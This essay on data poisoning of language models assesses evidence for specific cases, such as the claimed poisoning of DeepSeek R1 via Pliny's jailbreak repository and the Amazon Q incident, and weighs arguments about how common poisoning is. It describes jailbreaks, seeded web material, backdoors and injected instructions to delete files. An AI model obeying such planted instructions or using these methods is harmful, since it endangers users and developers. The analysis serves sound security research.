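Scammers have some reason to target training data, since a model that has learned a link can keep recommending it after GitHub or a search engine has removed the page. But they would have to wait months for a new model and keep the site running until then. Security companies keep adding scam addresses to blocklists, and by August 2025 the people behind SolanaApis had moved it to a slightly different address. A model that had learned the old address might send victims to a site the scammers no longer used.

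Developers can reduce the danger without knowing how a link got into a model's answer. They could check every address in the code against blocklists before showing it to the user, although this would catch only known scams. Chen and colleagues knew of no commercial model with such a check when they wrote. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter from Meta, flagged only 8% of the malicious programs. Giving GPT-4o a search tool and telling it to check its links helped more, lowering its failure rate from 50% to 29%.

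### The claim that DeepSeek R1 was poisoned

In February 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN and Pliny the Liberator announced what they considered a real case of poisoning in a widely used model. 0DIN is a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. Pliny is well known for publishing jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, and kept a GitHub repository of them for more than 25 models.

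In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a short request mentioning Pliny made DeepSeek's R1 model drop its restrictions. They concluded that R1 had learned this behaviour because DeepSeek trained it on Pliny's repository.

| Step | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| R1 dropped its restrictions without using the web | The authors' description of what happened |
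| It must therefore have known about Pliny's jailbreaks from training | The request mentioned Pliny and worked |
| DeepSeek's training data included the repository | No training documents, only R1's answer |
| The repository caused R1 to comply | No comparison with another request or model |
| This was deliberate poisoning | A discussion in July 2024 of how such an attack might work |

It is reasonable to accept that R1 wasn't searching, although the article includes no record that readers could check. R1 may well have learned something about Pliny in training, because people discuss Pliny's jailbreaks widely online. But the request made clear what kind of answer to give, so a model could have complied without having seen the repository, or after seeing only other people's posts about it.

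The authors treat the success of the request as confirmation that the training data were compromised, which is circular because the success is what they were trying to explain. They also cite a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosted the July discussions, that planted material would take about six months to show up in new models. R1's behaviour came to light in late January, which fits the prediction. But six months is a plausible gap between collecting data and releasing almost any model, so the timing is weak evidence of what was in R1's data.

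R1's weak safety training is a simpler explanation. Less than a week before the article appeared, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which R1 gave harmful answers to all 50 of the common jailbreak prompts they tried (Fortune, 2025). The prompts worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (ITPro).

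Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* reports similar results from a separate test, in which R1 came 17th out of 19 models. Attacks on R1 succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for o1-preview. Capitella, who discussed the results with the magazine, thought DeepSeek's team had neglected safety training.

If common jailbreaks already worked on R1, it isn't surprising that another one did. To show that R1 had a backdoor, the article would have needed evidence that the model refused similar requests that didn't mention Pliny. A simple test would be to replace the name with an invented one and keep everything else the same. If the altered request worked equally well, the name made no difference. The article reports no such test.

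### Did Pliny mean to influence training?

A public collection of jailbreaks is useful to people who want to try them, so its existence doesn't show that Pliny wrote it for models to learn from. There is better evidence of intent in a related case from about the same time. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model with the help of instructions that Pliny had "seeded into the internet months ago". The technology news site The Stack reported that the jailbreak got the model to produce obscene song lyrics.

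This suggests that Pliny wanted models to find the material. But Pliny said that the attack on Qwen used the model's search tool, and didn't call it poisoning. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection and said that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the repository. The planted material was therefore an attempt to influence models while they were in use, and perhaps also in training.

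Pliny had also written the supposed poison and helped write the article announcing its success, so there is good reason to want independent evidence. The evidence Figueroa and Pliny published shows at most an attempt to poison R1. DeepSeek could plausibly have collected the repository, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Evidence that would settle these cases

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data. The company could search that data for Pliny's repository or copies of it, and if there were none, the claim would be wrong. A match would show only that R1 had probably trained on the text. To learn whether the text changed R1's behaviour, DeepSeek would have to train a version without it and compare how the two respond to the same requests.

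Retraining a large model for this purpose would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to continue training two copies of a partly trained model, one with the repository and one without, and compare the results. Outsiders can download R1's weights, so they could also test whether it had memorised distinctive passages from the repository, as DFRLab did with propaganda in Llama. Even if R1 completed those passages correctly, that wouldn't explain why it obeyed the request.

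Scam links would be easier to study in a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could repeat the Toronto experiment on it, then search its training data for every malicious domain it produced. If a domain appeared in neither the data nor the request, the model must have guessed it. For domains that appeared in the data, researchers could train small models with and without the relevant pages and see whether the links disappeared.

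Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the scammers meant to poison models. Pages written to deceive people can have the same effect in training as pages written to target models, so investigators would also need evidence of intent, such as a plan, a private message or a confession from the scammers.

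## How common poisoning is: what the public record can and cannot show

Even a complete search of DeepSeek's training data would settle only one case. To estimate how common poisoning is, we need a count, and people who talk about its frequency may mean any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A few visible campaigns, such as the Pravda network's millions of items | Secret attempts, and proof of what most publishers intend |
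| Poisoned documents in corpora | Searches of Common Crawl, which found about 40,000 Pravda pages and 564 documents from tools that obstruct crawlers | Developers' private corpora, and sources nobody thought to search for |
| Models changed | Experiments and demonstrations | A comparison between a public model and a version trained without the poison |
| People harmed | No confirmed case | A loss that leads back to training data rather than search |

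Poisoned documents are the best measured, because anyone can search Common Crawl and the open corpora built from it. But researchers can only search for sources they already suspect, such as the Pravda network, so they miss pages planted by a careful attacker.

None of these figures can substitute for another. A campaign can publish millions of pages without changing any model, while one person working alone can fine-tune a poisoned model. The number of victims also can't be worked out from the number of poisoned models, because a poisoned copy on Hugging Face might never be used, while a backdoor in a model behind a popular chatbot could affect millions of people.

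### What the incident catalogues count

Several organisations collect reports of attacks on AI systems. The most useful collection here is ATLAS, which the US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) maintains for security teams. It labels each case as an incident (a real attack) or an exercise (a demonstration by researchers). By July 2026 its case numbers had reached 68, and at least eight case titles contained some form of the word "poison".

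| Case | Label | What the attacker or researcher used |
|---|---|---|
| Tay Poisoning | Incident | Conversations with a chatbot |
| VirusTotal Poisoning | Incident | Malware samples that security companies share |
| Poisoned Postmark MCP Server | Incident | Software that connects AI agents to an email service |
| PoisonGPT | Exercise | An altered copy of an open language model |
| Split-View Attack | Exercise | Expired web domains listed in datasets |
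| Poisoned ClawdBot Skill | Exercise | An add-on for an AI assistant |
| Remote Poisoned MCP Tool | Exercise | The description of a tool that agents use |
| Poisoned GGUF Templates | Exercise | Chat templates inside model files |

Of the three incidents, only Tay might have involved a language model's training data, and the evidence shows at most an attempt. The Postmark case was ordinary malicious software. An attacker published a working program, waited until people were downloading it more than 1,000 times a week, and then released an update that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email.

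The VirusTotal case did involve training data, but for programs that recognise malware. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a page on a third-party copy of ATLAS, describes how researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to turn an existing sample into many variants and had uploaded them to VirusTotal, where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies' products began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run. MITRE treats this as successful poisoning of the classifiers' training data. It may have been, but a classifier could also recognise a near copy of known ransomware without having learned anything new.

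PromptRiskDB lists only three cases under the technique of poisoning training data: Tay, VirusTotal and the split-view attack, which is the expired-domain method that Carlini and colleagues described. The more recent additions to ATLAS, its 57 highest-numbered cases, include 14 incidents, and none of them describes training data poisoning.

MITRE also gives each technique a maturity rating, which its *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Training Data Poisoning" has the top rating, "Realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. "Poison AI Model", a technique that includes training a model on poisoned data, is only "Demonstrated". The two ratings are consistent if attackers have tampered with data but nobody has caught them changing a model that way. Neither rating measures frequency, since a single incident involving any kind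 of AI system is enough for "Realized".

The growth of the catalogue doesn't measure frequency either. ATLAS had 33 cases in September 2025 and roughly doubled over the next ten months, partly because MITRE has worked to collect more. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a new system for capturing incidents, which MITRE set up with 15 partners including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Some of the newer entries also concern events from years earlier. MITRE presents the collection as reported cases, some of them submitted by victims and researchers, and not as a census.

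Combining catalogues would count some events twice. At least three ATLAS entries cite the AI Incident Database, another public collection, for the same events. These entries concern software packages that chatbots invented, stolen access to cloud-based models, and a tool for faking identity checks, so they would not affect a count of poisoning cases.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news articles, has one entry on the paid recommendations in China, which were search manipulation, and another on the supposed poisoning industry there. The second entry names no victim, but the program that writes the summaries classifies it as an incident rather than a hazard (something that could cause harm but hasn't yet), with the explanation that such attacks "have already caused or are causing harms". Someone counting entries would therefore add one incident based on an article about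 poisoning in general. The page carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

### Research that becomes a "real-world" case

Lists written for policymakers can further blur the line between incidents and demonstrations. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four "prominent real-world" case studies. The first is Tay, and the second combines the expired domains and the timed Wikipedia edits, which researchers investigated without poisoning anything. Its account of the second case correctly says that researchers demonstrated these attacks, but the introduction to the case studies attributes the attacks to "technically sophisticated adversaries", and the executive summary refers to "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION".

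The fourth case was also research. In 2018 Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attack changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%. The model was a simple statistical one in a controlled study, and no patient received a wrong dose. Hershkovitz calls the attack a research demonstration but still lists it as a real-world case.

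Hershkovitz reports that investigators found more than 1,900 links to the Pravda network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Wikipedia is a second way for the network's claims to reach training data, because an editor may repeat a claim in an article and cite a Pravda site for it. But a link doesn't bring the linked page into a corpus, and editors can also cite a propaganda site to discuss it. The links are evidence that material from the network reached a source developers use, but not that a model learned from it, so they don't fully support Hershkovitz's conclusion that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data".

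None of the four cases shows that an attacker's data changed a language model in public use. The memorandum also states that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents at public model repositories to contractors and companies aligned with governments. The footnote for this claim lists studies of attack methods, NIST's catalogue of attacks and a law journal article, with no obvious report of an incident that a reader could count. For the claim that criminals sell "data poisoning-as-a-service", Hershkovitz cites a web article on the business model and a set of predictions for 2025, among other works.

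The memorandum is more useful as an account of what attackers could do than as evidence of how common poisoning is. Its advice to keep records of where data came from would be sensible even if nobody had yet poisoned a public model.

### The survey in which a quarter of firms reported poisoning

The largest figure for how common poisoning is comes from a survey by IO, also called ISMS.online, which sells software for managing security and compliance (Muncaster, 2025, *The state of information security report 2025*). The research firm Censuswide polled 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. When asked which types of security incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, 26% chose AI data poisoning.

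If those answers were right, poisoning was more common than ransomware (reported by 19%) and almost as common as malware (29%), which is hard to believe. A company may never notice that its model has been poisoned, whereas it knows at once when ransomware has locked its files. To recognise poisoning, respondents would normally have to work for a firm that trains or fine-tunes models, and someone there would have to find the altered examples and work out that an attacker had put them there. Large AI developers struggle to do this, and the survey included businesses with fewer than 50 employees.

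Muncaster connects the result with a trend towards "homegrown" language-model systems. Some 79% of respondents said their firms had adopted new technologies such as AI in the past year, but a firm can adopt AI by buying a chatbot subscription. In discussing the result, Muncaster doesn't say how many of the firms trained a model or how the questionnaire explained data poisoning. Respondents could have been thinking of false documents in a search system, a manipulated spam filter, a failed poisoning attempt or simply bad data.

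A small amount of misunderstanding can swamp a rare event in a survey. Suppose that 1% of firms really had suffered poisoning and all of them said so, while a quarter of the other firms chose it by mistake. The share reporting it would be:

0.01 + (0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 0.26

These numbers are invented, but they show that the survey result is compatible with a true rate of 1%, or of zero if 26% of respondents misunderstood. The large sample doesn't help, because asking more people the same unclear question produces the same error.

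Other answers suggest that many respondents interpreted the questions loosely. Only 31% reported a data breach, yet 80% said some of their organisation's data had been compromised, and 71% said their business had been fined for a breach or for violating data protection rules. The survey also found that 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, which is far more confidence than the research on detection supports.

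Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported the survey answers as fact and added a definition of poisoning as interference with a model's training data. SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) went further, saying the result indicated "a higher prevalence than previously thought". Muncaster's comparison with the previous year covers seven types of incident but not data poisoning, so the survey offers no earlier figure to support that claim.

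The survey is evidence that security staff worry about poisoning and think it has happened to them. A better survey would ask only firms that train models. It would describe poisoning in plain words, then ask how the firm found the altered data and how the model's behavior changed. It would still undercount poisoning, because some firms won't have noticed it.

### What companies disclose

Developers are in the best position to know whether somebody has poisoned their models. None of their statements about Tay, the ByteDance intern, Grok's system prompt or ChatGPT's flattery confirms that an attacker poisoned the training data. But each statement concerns only one event, so they don't show that the companies have never found poisoned data.

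A company that found poisoned data in its training set would have several reasons to keep quiet. Customers might leave, investors might ask what else it had missed, and other attackers might copy the method. The company might also be unsure what it had found, since a false article in a corpus could be propaganda, an honest mistake or a joke. If it found the poisoned data before release, it could delete the data and carry on. Even after release, a company that runs its own chatbot can replace the model without users having to do anything.

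Few laws require a company to tell the public that its training data was poisoned. European data protection law requires organisations to report breaches of personal data, but planting a false article in a corpus doesn't normally expose anyone's data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as deaths or serious damage to property. A developer that found a backdoor before it caused such harm might therefore not have to report it. Even when a developer does report an incident, the report goes to regulators, who don't have to publish it.

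Companies sometimes disclose attacks on themselves. MITRE lists the affected company or project as the source for at least five of the 14 recent ATLAS incidents. But these organisations had reasons to speak that a victim of data poisoning might lack. PyTorch, which makes software for training models, needed to warn users who had a malicious package on their computers. Anthropic was accusing three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and Microsoft was taking a criminal group to court.

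Amazon's case also shows how slowly a company can notice tampering that anyone could read. On 13 July 2025, someone used a badly restricted access token to add instructions to the code of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The instructions, in plain English, told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the code four days later and did not acknowledge the problem until 23 July. An error in the code kept the instructions from running. Poisoned examples in a private dataset would be harder to notice, and outsiders could not point them out.

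### Why three known cases could mean six or three hundred

The number of cases the public knows about depends on how many there are, how many of those somebody detects, and how many of the detected ones somebody discloses:

known cases = real cases × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show how different situations could lead to the same public record.

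| Real cases | Chance of detection | Cases detected | Chance of disclosure | Cases known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 300 | 5% | 15 | 20% | 3 |

The last column alone isn't enough to tell which row is true. Finding a fourth case wouldn't help much, because slightly different numbers in each row would account for it. To choose between the rows, researchers need independent evidence about detection and disclosure.

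The formula also assumes that the known cases are real cases of poisoning. A catalogue might count Tay, the hot-dog article and the claim about DeepSeek R1, but there is no proof that poisoned training data changed the model in any of them. There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of malicious poisoning in widely used commercial language models.

Some attacks are also more likely to be detected and disclosed than others. McAfee found the altered ransomware samples partly because so many arrived at once, all with the same compile time, a record of when a program was built. Constant crashes gave ByteDance's engineers reason to investigate. The attacks that become public are therefore likely to be clumsier and more disruptive than the rest, which makes them a misleading sample.

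### How well can anyone find an unknown backdoor?

A tester who knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor the behaviour it sets off can't try every possibility. If a model uses 100,000 different tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are 10^25 possible triggers, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 300 million years.

Researchers look for indirect signs of a backdoor, such as unusual patterns inside the model. Microsoft's work on a scanner for open-weight models is one example. Developers usually test such scanners on backdoors that they or other researchers planted, so a good result shows that the scanner finds those kinds of backdoor. Attackers may use different kinds, and they can run a public scanner on their own poisoned models until they find one it misses.

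False beliefs planted by poisoning have no hidden trigger to find. Anyone who asks about the subject will see the false answer, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from poisoning or is an ordinary mistake. The program in the NYU Langone study caught most of the false medical content, but few subjects have a database like the one it relied on. It also finds false statements whatever their cause, so using it to count poisoning would include accidental contamination and hallucinations.

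Hershkovitz notes that tools for screening data before training have trouble detecting poisoned examples designed to look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions.

Even an accurate scanner could flag far more models than actually have backdoors. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 10 out of 10,000 models had backdoors, it would flag 9 of them and about 100 clean models, for a total roughly 11 times the true number. If none had backdoors, it would still flag about 100. Investigators would have to examine each flagged model by hand, and they might not be able to tell whether it had a subtle backdoor.

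No one can calculate what share of real backdoors investigators find, because that would require knowing how many they missed. Zhang and colleagues want developers to plant harmless backdoors in their own models. Developers could get a partial answer by asking a separate team to find these backdoors without telling it which models have them. A high detection rate would make the lack of public cases more reassuring, but only for backdoors like the planted ones and only for models that somebody had examined.

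### The argument from silence

People who think poisoning is rare can point to the lack of confirmed cases. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If attackers had poisoned many models, investigators would have found a good number of them.
2. Those investigators, or the companies affected, would have told the public.
3. The public has heard of hardly any confirmed cases.
4. So attackers have probably poisoned few models.

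The third premise is true. The first is doubtful for backdoors, which are hard to find, and for false claims on subjects that few people ask about. The first premise is much stronger for poisoning with obvious effects, because popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users who would notice gibberish or a strange answer to a common question. For example, the public noticed quickly when Grok began talking about South Africa in unrelated conversations.

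The second premise is partly true. A developer may keep quiet about poisoning, but security companies compete to announce discoveries. Some poisoners also want publicity, as the protesters and Pliny did, though spies and thieves have good reason to stay silent.

How far the silence should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each case is to become public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there have been 3 cases or 300. If each case had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be:

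- with 3 cases: 0.99^3 ≈ 97%
- with 300 cases: 0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Silence would then be strong evidence for the lower number, and the person should become about 95% confident in it. If each case had only a 0.1% chance of becoming public, the two figures would be 99.7% and 74%, and the person's confidence in the lower number should rise only from 50% to about 57%. This calculation treats cases as independent, although one good new detection method might expose many at once. It also leaves out delay, since a backdoor planted last year might not be in a released model yet.

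If poisoning had already done widespread, visible damage, somebody would very likely have noticed, even if they didn't immediately identify the cause. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that such damage has occurred, but it does little to rule out backdoors in some models that nobody has used.

### The argument from ease

Other people argue that poisoning must be common because it is so easy. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, published on 4 December, gives the usual support for this view. The article cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to open a backdoor, and adds that "a few hundred files can easily evade detection" because training data are so large and varied. Hershkovitz similarly stresses that many kinds of attacker have a plausible way in, and that poisoning often takes less than a conventional cyberattack. The full argument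 would be:

1. Poisoning a model takes little money, skill or access.
2. Many people and governments have a motive.
3. Victims seldom detect it, so attackers run little risk.
4. People generally do what is cheap, useful and safe.
5. So attackers have probably poisoned many models.

The first premise combines writing 250 documents, which is easy, with getting them into a particular developer's corpus, which is not. The figure of 250 also comes from tests of a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and a similar amount of poison had far less effect on Hu and colleagues' agent. The premise is more convincing for insiders and for people who release poisoned copies of open-weight models, because they avoid many of these obstacles. But far fewer people are insiders, and a poisoned copy still has to attract users.

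The second premise is true, but someone who wants to influence a model's answers doesn't necessarily have a motive to poison its training data. Planting web pages for the model to find when it searches is quicker, as Germain and the sellers of paid recommendations in China found. They could also see whether their method had worked, which is much harder with training data poisoning.

Real attackers seem to prefer simpler methods. The recent incidents in ATLAS include stolen passwords, malicious software packages and a man who fooled an identity check by wearing a wig. In another incident, criminals got their fake websites past an image-recognition model by making simple changes to company logos. The studies MITRE cites for that case include *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, whose title refers to a mathematical technique that researchers use to design attacks. Simple attacks may also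 be easier to discover, so this evidence has the same weakness as every other count. Still, it shows that attackers can often get money or access without poisoning anything.

The third premise, that poisoning is hard to detect, removes an objection to the conclusion but adds no support for it. If poisoning is hard to detect, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare. But the lack of known cases doesn't suggest that hidden poisoning exists either, since the public record would look the same without it. Attackers also face the detection problem, because they can't easily tell whether their own poison survived.

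The fourth premise has many exceptions. Plenty of harmful acts are easy to commit and hard to trace, yet few people commit them. Ease is a good reason to expect some poisoning attempts, and the protest and propaganda campaigns confirm that they happen. Estimating how many succeed would require knowing how many people try, how often their text reaches a corpus, and how often it then changes a model. Researchers have estimated the second for web comments in one open pipeline and the third for small experimental models, but the number of people who try is unknown.

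Hershkovitz recommends that the people responsible for government AI systems "assume that some level of poisoning will occur" and plan for it. That can be good advice even if poisoning is rare, just as a hospital keeps a backup generator without expecting frequent power cuts. The value of the advice depends on how often poisoning happens, how much damage one poisoned model could do, and what the precautions cost.
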